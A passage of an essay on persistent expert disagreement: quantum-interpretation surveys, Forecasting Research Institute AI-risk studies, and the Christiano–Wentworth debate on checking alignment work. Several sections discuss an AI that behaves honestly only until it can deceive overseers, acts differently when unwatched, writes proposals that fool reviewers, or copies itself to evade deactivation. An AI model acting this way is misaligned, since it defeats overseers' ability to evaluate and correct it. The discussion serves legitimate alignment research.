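Another team reported in 2025 that the measured speed of particles inside a barrier contradicted pilot-wave theory. *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025) objects that pilot-wave theory and standard quantum mechanics make the same predictions, so any result that conflicts with one must conflict with the other. The experimenters stand by their claim in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025). *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (2026) traces the conflict to a plausible assumption that is wrong in both theories.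 The critics seem to have the better case.

*The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (Wallace, 2022) makes a more serious objection. Pilot-wave and collapse theories were built for particles moving much slower than light. Wallace argues that nobody has successfully extended either to quantum field theory, which physicists need for most of their results, including a full explanation of why the sky is blue. On this view, the evidence already favours many worlds over both. Egg and Saatsi answer that work on such extensions may be far enough along to count, and that many worlds has its own difficulty explaining probabilities.

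Even if Wallace is right, his argument counts only against views that 11% of Nature's respondents hold. The Copenhagen, epistemic and many-worlds camps, which make up 68% of respondents, disagree mostly about how to interpret the same mathematics, a question Wallace deliberately sets aside.

### Whether training sorts physicists into camps

Physicists may also hold the views they learned from their teachers. Jedlička and colleagues think teaching is one likely reason for Copenhagen's long lead. In Nature's survey, almost half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, compared with 33% of theorists and 20% of people who had researched the foundations or philosophy of the subject.

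Sorting by opinion is even clearer at conferences. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) polled 33 people at a meeting in Austria, and none of them chose pilot-wave theory. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) put the same questions to 76 people at a meeting in Germany, and 63% chose it. Norsen and Nelson attribute the difference to who was invited. Opinions on separate questions are also correlated. In the Physics Magazine survey, 87 people chose both many worlds and a multiverse explanation of the physical constants, whereas about 36 would have done so if the two answers were unrelated.

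Some evidence points the other way. *The measurement problem, measured* (CERN Courier, 2025) breaks down Nature's results by career stage and finds a diversity of views in every generation, and Gibney reports that where respondents had worked seemed to matter little. Sorting probably explains much about who holds which view. It explains less well why the dispute lasts, because people from all the camps still accept the same calculations. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, people can choose an answer based on their training and taste without making a mistake.

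Sorting into camps may have damaged physicists' judgement on at least one question. In the 1960s John Bell proved that certain assumptions limit how strongly distant measurements can be correlated. The correlations found in experiments exceed that limit, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. At the Austrian meeting, 52% took this to show that "unperformed measurements have no results". In Germany only 3% did, while 74% concluded that nature is in some sense nonlocal. Norsen and Nelson find this the most embarrassing of their results, because the question is which premises a theorem needs, and that shouldn't depend on taste. Some of the gap may come from how people read the answers, since Schlosshauer and colleagues warn that people who tick the same answer can mean different things by every word in it. Still, the gap suggests that experts from different camps can disagree about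 a step in an argument as well as about its conclusion.

### Lasting and temporary underdetermination

Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the available evidence does not decide it. The underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could decide the question, and temporary if later evidence could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a standard example of the permanent kind: Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. The orbit of Uranus was a temporary case. The planet strayed from the path astronomers had calculated, and they could blame either Newton's theory or an unseen planet until the discovery of Neptune in 1846 settled the matter.

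It can be hard to tell whether evidence could eventually settle a dispute. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that new instruments change what people can observe, so future observations may distinguish theories that seem equivalent now. The dispute between Copenhagen and many worlds looks lasting, yet 58% of respondents to Nature's survey expected experiments to help decide between viable approaches.

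Many alignment questions are open only temporarily. For example, one hypothesis might be that a future AI will be honest with its overseers, and another that it will behave honestly until it can deceive them successfully. The second resembles the philosopher André Kukla's recipe for inventing a rival to any theory, which is to say that the theory holds when someone is observing the world and that something else happens otherwise. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, dismisses such rivals as ordinary scepticism. That is reasonable for theories about planets, but a capable AI might be able to tell when people are watching, and might have a reason to act differently when they aren't.

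The two hypotheses do predict different behaviour eventually. How soon the evidence arrives depends on how often a deceptive AI would slip up. If an honest AI passes every test and a deceptive one fails each test with an independent probability ε, then *n* passed tests multiply the odds of deception by

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε = 1%, 300 passed tests cut the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. If ε = 0, passing more tests doesn't change the odds, and the decisive evidence is the deception itself. Yudkowsky warned about this case because the AI may be too powerful for people to correct by the time it deceives them.

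Even early evidence may not settle the question for long. Stanford argues that temporary underdetermination, in which the available evidence is not yet enough to choose between theories, is a serious problem if it recurs, as it has in science whenever researchers failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. In alignment, it could recur with every new generation of AI, because tests of one system can be used to predict what a more capable successor will do only if the two are alike in the relevant ways.

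Physicists can wait for more evidence, and Egg and Saatsi list "wait-and-see" among the possible responses to the quantum dispute, though they find it unsatisfying. A developer who has to decide this month whether to release an AI system can't use evidence that will arrive next year, so for that decision a temporary gap in the evidence is as bad as a lasting one. Forecasts about AI risk that resolve only in 2100 also can't be checked in time, and some philosophical disputes may never be resolved.

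If an AI writes an argument that its successor will be honest, a good checker may have to conclude that the evidence doesn't show it. That verdict would be correct and would block a bad argument, but the developer still would not know whether to release the successor. More skilled judges could not settle that question. The developer would need earlier evidence, for example from tests likely to expose a deceptive system.

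## Forecasters and AI experts who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice held long, well-run discussions about AI risk, with 169 people in 2022 and 22 in 2023. Both times, the participants' forecasts hardly moved. If people disagreed simply because they rarely hear the other side's best arguments from someone who believes them, these discussions should have brought their forecasts closer together.

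### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on the threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to share good arguments.

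*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the gap probably reflects different general views of how fragile the world is.

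Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, people who start with a prior probability and revise it methodically as evidence comes in. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians cannot disagree if they start with the same priors and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality (as summarised in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

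Real people needn't start from the same priors, and then even flawless reasoners can hear the same arguments and stay apart. A Bayesian updates by the rule

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

Someone who puts the risk at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and someone at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. An argument that doubles both people's odds raises the first person's estimate to 40% and the second's to 0.2%. The first person's odds are still 333 times the second's, and the gap in percentage points has grown.

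Karger and colleagues favor confirmation bias as the explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their views, especially on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by a poor score. They note as evidence that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern of forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI, but not soon, would forecast that way. They also note that these participants overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. That is stronger evidence, though it may only mean that these participants mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

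### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results blamed its format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that discussing AI alongside a dozen other questions left them too little time to absorb those arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

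For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of eleven people. In the tournament, the sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

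All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Between calls, the two groups argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

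| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. The sceptics' arguments explain little of this. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation and other responses to AI risk, which was getting far more attention after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. The study had no control group of people who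 just followed the news for eight weeks, so the discussion may not have caused even the small change that occurred.

Opponents in other fields also tend to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars on whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% in effect answered "it's complicated".

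### How the organisers scored a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. The organisers turned the best ideas into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for hour-long forecasts on four.

For each question, participants estimated the probability *p* that the event would happen and the risk *r*₁ of a catastrophe if it did. The organisers worked out the risk *r*₀ if it did not happen from the participant's overall forecast *r*, using

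*r* = *p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀.

They then calculated how much the answer would tell that person, which they call the value of information. The standard formula from information theory reproduces their figures:

value of information = *H*(*r*) − [*p* *H*(*r*₁) + (1 − *p*) *H*(*r*₀)],

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*) measures how uncertain someone with forecast *x* is. A good question has to have a real chance of going either way, and its answer has to matter. In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the overall risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if none does, she would lower it to 15.7%. The answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which was a high score by the standards of this study.

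A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this measure was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

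| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The gap would widen if METR found the abilities and narrow if it didn't. To combine the two cases, the organisers used a compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates of the chance, which comes to 22.2%. The expected gap is then

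0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or about one point less than now. The report's figure of 5% (5.35%, to be exact) comes from measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% counts for more than it does in percentage points. In plain points the reduction is 4.6%.

A low figure like 5% was almost guaranteed, so it does not show that evidence could hardly affect the dispute. Consistent people cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction, because then they should do so now. Yael's later forecast still averages 22.9% across both outcomes if the first has the 31.5% chance Yael gives it. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation gives that outcome a 22.2% chance instead. If Yael is right about the chance, the gap will on average not shrink, and if Blake is right, it will shrink by about 1.8 points. The Forecasting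 Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The score also covers one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask how people would update if several surprising things happened together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap the answers will together close by 2030.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

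Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four hypotheses. The first is that the participants were badly chosen, hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. This is a version of the unreliable-judges explanation, since people can't judge an argument well if they have misunderstood it.

A survey at the end asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave the same reasons for scepticism that the sceptics had given themselves: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing every human is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theory. The sceptics correctly named the concerned side's arguments as the difficulty of alignment, the speed of AI progress and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the hypothesis, which seems about right.

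One reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the argument that avoiding extinction would itself require many things to go right, which was at the top of the concerned group's own list. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

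Summarising an argument is also easier than finding the mistake in it. A student can explain a false proof clearly and still believe it. A person checking an AI's work would need to find its mistakes, but nobody in the study had to say which step of an argument failed or look for an error that the organisers had planted.

The participants' judgements seem to have been noisy. The organisers asked them almost the same question about METR twice, first giving them ten minutes to make a forecast and later an hour. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities fell from 40% to 25%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if METR found them rose from 0.25% to 1%. More thought and slightly different wording could explain the changes, but a fourfold difference between two answers is a reason not to take small differences between cruxes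 seriously.

### What they expected by 2030 and later

The second hypothesis is that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. That would have been the easiest kind of hidden crux to resolve, because we would soon know who was right. The groups' starting forecasts were 25% and 0.1%, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that different expectations about events by 2030 explained little of this gap. The table gives group medians for five of the questions.

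| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds an AI that can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Someone finds a solution to alignment that works in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
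| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The METR result would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, so evidence could change the sceptics' minds, but they thought this evidence very unlikely to appear. A solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the concerned group's worry but none of the median sceptic's. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as an example of how the concerned group trusts theoretical arguments and alignment experts more than the sceptics do. The answers to six questions, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, would make no difference to the median person in either group.

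Participants also disagreed about how to interpret the same event. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Each group included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The METR question had a similar problem, since a few concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, as a sign that testers had caught the danger in time.

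The third hypothesis, that the groups mainly had different expectations for the long run, has much better evidence. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need humans, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption.

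This looks like a hidden assumption that the discussion brought to light. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.12% because they doubted that very capable AI would soon take over or want to kill people, not because they doubted that AI would ever be very capable. The groups' medians for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. The participants couldn't settle this narrower question either, because the evidence they needed may not arrive for decades. The hidden assumption therefore explains part of the disagreement, and underdetermination, at least of the temporary kind, explains the rest.

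The groups came closest on a broader question: whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group thought most of the danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise this agreement, but also note that the median sceptic was more optimistic than at least three quarters of the concerned participants.

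### Long arguments and trusted peers

The fourth hypothesis is that the groups saw the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, also portrays the sceptics as more confident that society can survive shocks. Differences like these act as priors, and the arithmetic of odds shows that they can persist however many arguments two people share.

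The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Moderate disagreement about each step can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. If an argument depends on six independent steps, someone who gives each step a 90% chance of being true should give the conclusion 53%, but someone who gives each step 60% should give it less than 5%.

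The concerned group applied the same reasoning to survival, arguing that many things must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. The calculation therefore doesn't favour the sceptics by itself. Whether it makes extinction or survival look unlikely depends on which outcome someone takes as the default, and the participants never agreed on that.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew different lessons. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory only because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. The same reader thought that trusting long arguments only about AI would look like special pleading, and asked whether the concerned group also trusts them on other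 topics, which the study didn't test.

Conceptual alignment research often consists of long theoretical arguments, so a difference in how much people trust such arguments would affect how they check the research. A sceptic who discounts all of them will reject most of the good ones along with most of the bad, while a reader who trusts them more will accept more of both. Neither habit shows that a person can tell a good argument from a bad one of the same length, and the study has no evidence on that skill for either group.

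The third notable finding is about whose opinions people trusted. Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, under the alias Gus, explained that these researchers think very differently, so if their arguments are unconvincing now, a change in their opinion needn't matter either.

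Answering this question would probably also push the two groups further apart. A concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so Riley's estimate would probably move further from Claire's.

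Trusting one's peers can be sensible. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information than trying to conform. People who can't check everything themselves have to rely on others' judgement, and they naturally choose people whose reasoning seems sound. But this makes a group slow to correct a mistake that all its members share, and it is one way sorting could keep a dispute going after everyone has heard the arguments.

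Because the study had only 22 participants, Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably tell many questions' scores apart, although the top few rankings held up. The concerned participants came largely through one funder and its community, and all the sceptics came from one tournament. Eleven AI safety researchers from somewhere else might have had different cruxes and trusted different people.

### How the 2022 forecasts have turned out

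Neither group could persuade the other, but events might still show which one to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
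|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The weight of these four results is probably nearer to that of a single question than of four independent tests, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them together. On a single question, the experts' average of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7% favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the four tests were independent, multiplying the ratios of the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

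Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predict either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters could therefore improve their overall score by generally expecting little to happen, even though that expectation did badly on AI. It did better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

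The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low estimates of the risk. Their track records therefore give no clear reason to trust one side over the other on AI risk. Few questions had been resolved, so a modest correlation might still appear.

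The benchmark results support the experts' view on the speed of AI progress. But speed was only part of the dispute in 2023, when the median sceptic already expected powerful AI by 2100. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics ten years earlier than expected is little evidence about whether it would try to kill people.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study also resolve in 2030.

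Even the final answer in 2100 would be a poor test of the forecasts. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 0.12% had given that outcome 99.88%, and one who said 20% had given it 80%. The result favours the first by only

99.88 / 80 ≈ 1.25,

and someone who had considered both equally good judges beforehand would now give the sceptic a 56% chance of being the better one. It would take about fourteen comparable and independent events, all ending well, to favour the low forecast by more than 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the high forecast by about 167 to 1, but probably nobody would be around to keep score. A track record can therefore only help through other, more frequent events, and only if skill at predicting those carries over.

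### What the forecasters thought in 2026

The institute also surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on the pace and importance of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert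 in 2050.

These people changed their views without eight weeks of organised debate, most likely because AI kept improving. The superforecasters probably changed theirs more because they had started further behind. This fits temporary underdetermination well. It also counts in favour of the superforecasters as judges, since they changed their minds when the evidence came in.

Superforecasters and experts may still disagree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's summary doesn't give a separate superforecaster median for that question, but it does for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills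 at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters thought this more likely than experts did, with medians of 70% and 62%.

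## The dispute over whether checking alignment work is easier than doing it

The forecasters had moderators and eight weeks to look for their cruxes, and the questions they scored closed little of the gap between them. A few alignment researchers have looked for a crux without moderators, in several years of posts and comments about how hard alignment work is to check. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, and Paul Christiano think people can recognise good alignment work more easily than they can produce it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagree when the people checking lack the expertise to do the work themselves.

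### Leike's plan and Wentworth's objection

Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers may not have to solve alignment once and for all. They could instead build a less ambitious system that helps them find better alignment techniques. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) lists this as one of three parts of OpenAI's approach, along with better training on human ratings and AI help for human evaluators. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the superalignment team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

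Leike claimed that checking is easier than doing for academic research, including alignment research, but not for every task. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave two counterexamples: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is much easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make it.

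Christiano and Wentworth had the main exchange under the 2022 post, and Leike also took part. Wentworth based his objection on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking quality once people optimise for it. A developer who rewards an AI for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for proposals that fool the reviewer. Wentworth wrote that evaluation isn't easier than generation when this is the main danger.

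Christiano answered that it depends on the field. In mathematics, people can recognise proofs they could never have found, and the gap between checking and doing is similarly large in physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated a formal theorem. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and checking isn't much easier than doing. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, and thought some kinds of alignment work were much easier to evaluate than others.

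Wentworth thought that in the fields where work is easy to check, researchers have found very robust ways to formulate the concepts they care about, which he calls "True Names". Alignment researchers don't have these yet, and his own kind of research aims to find them. Christiano was not convinced, because people can also recognise a robust formulation more easily than they can invent one. He added that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation".

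### A counting argument and a possible crux

Wentworth then asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. A human evaluator would judge some of them to be good alignment proposals, and only some of those would actually be good. Among so many documents, each extra complicated requirement exponentially reduces the number that qualify, so proposals that merely look good vastly outnumber good ones.

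Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, the share that works is

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Closer scrutiny would reduce the number that look promising, perhaps from 2³⁰⁰ after a quick check during training to 2¹⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought about each for five years. Even then, only about one in a quadrillion of those would work.

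Christiano objected that the same argument applies to human researchers, and would mean that almost everything they write that looks good is bad, which he thought was only partly true. He suggested imagining instead that the work is delegated to sociopathic humans. He said fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to become easier fairly quickly when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth replied that people can trust their own thought process and explain it clearly enough for others to follow, whereas an AI probably thinks so differently from people that it could fake a readable line of reasoning more easily than it could follow one.

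The count is a poor guide to the risk, because no author picks at random from all the documents that look good. The risk depends on how often the author writes good proposals and how well the judge separates them from bad ones:

odds that an approved proposal is good = odds that any proposal is good × (chance of approving a good one / chance of approving a bad one).

Suppose 10% of an AI's proposals are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved proposals are then good. If the AI learns to write bad proposals that the judge also approves 90% of the time, approval carries no information, and only 10% of the approved proposals are good. Wentworth expects training to raise the approval rate for bad proposals. Christiano expects the result to depend heavily on how good the judge is.

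Christiano then summarised the disagreement. He understood Wentworth to be claiming that evaluation is no easier than generation unless people are nearly perfect at evaluating. Christiano thought this was obviously wrong, and was happy to end the discussion there if his summary was fair. Wentworth replied, "Yup, that sounds like a crux," and bookmarked it for later.

Leike was less optimistic about unaided human judgement than his plan might suggest. He strongly agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought training on human ratings should be enough for his minimal system if people could reliably refuse every bad proposal, but he thought it unlikely that they could. He relied instead on the weaker claim that people with AI help can evaluate alignment proposals better than they can write them.

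He also noted that a judge doesn't have to approve every good proposal, since the AI can always write more. In the example above, if a judge approved only 1% of the good proposals and 0.01% of the bad ones, about 92% of the approved proposals would be good. The AI would have to write about a thousand proposals for each good one approved. But strictness only helps if the judge can still tell good proposals from the most convincing bad ones.

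A fourth participant thought the history of cryptography showed that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Christiano replied that recognising a good encryption system is still clearly easier than designing one. The fourth participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort cryptographers had already spent learning what makes such a system secure.

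Both views can be right. If learning what to look for takes 100 units of effort and designing the system takes 10 more, then producing a good system from nothing takes 110 units and checking one takes at least 100, so checking saves at most 9%. Once cryptographers know what to look for, they can check the next system with far less effort than it would take to design it. Much of the argument about alignment is therefore about how much of this learning researchers have already done. Wentworth thinks most of it remains to be done.

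### Buyers who can't do the work themselves

Wentworth often argues from everyday purchases. In another discussion he described an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app to track customers, which turned out badly. A commenter pointed out that people don't need to program to notice that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but that he couldn't tell competent developers from incompetent ones before hiring them, and couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app.

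Another commenter replied that buyers can often judge a result without any expertise. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, because anyone could see whether it had happened. The commenter conceded that alignment currently has no equivalent test. Without one, a company that commissions alignment research from an AI can't rely on such a prize and is in the same position as the uncle.

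Wentworth and Christiano examined a portable air conditioner more closely than any other example. In Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), it is the top-rated new model on Amazon, with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. The machine has a single hose. It heats some of the room's air and blows it out of the window, so outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air instead. None of the reviews Wentworth read mentioned the problem.

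He concluded that manufacturers fix only the problems their customers notice, and he expected the same of AI companies. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether AI develops slowly enough for people to correct mistakes as they go, because the hard parts of alignment are the problems nobody can see, and waiting longer doesn't make them visible.

Christiano agreed that people can paper over alignment problems even if they have a long time to fix them, but he thought the example was a bad one. He estimated the loss with a simple formula:

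share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) / (exhaust − indoor temperature).

A single-hose air conditioner with exhaust at 130°F wastes 15/60, or 25%, of its cooling when it cools a room to 70°F on an 85°F day. He estimated the loss in practice at 25–30%, and thought many buyers would reasonably accept it because a single hose is more convenient. He found it jarring that Wentworth had trusted a clever argument over many customers' reported experience without exploring the conflict between them.

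### What the efficiency figures showed

Christiano had also pointed out that official efficiency ratings probably took the leak into account. Wentworth looked up how the US Department of Energy calculates them. The room is always at 80°F. The rating gives 80% of the weight to a test with 83°F outdoors and 20% to a test with 95°F outdoors, so the average difference is only

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4°F.

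Christiano's formula gives a loss of about 11% under those conditions. He accepted that the rating overstated the performance of one-hose machines, and suggested that 10°F was closer to normal use. Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) cites comments from the department's rulemaking suggesting that manufacturers feared one-hose machines might not be viable if the ratings fully counted the leak. Regulators had therefore noticed the problem that the reviewers missed, but their solution hid much of it.

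Wentworth decided to test the machine by attaching a second hose, made of cardboard. He predicted that two hoses would cool the room at least 50% further below the outdoor temperature than one, and most likely about 100% further. Christiano's estimate of the loss implied 33–43%. Before running the test, Wentworth considered what he would do if the result surprised him. He wrote that in a world where people usually notice problems, he would put more effort into strategies such as making AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause.

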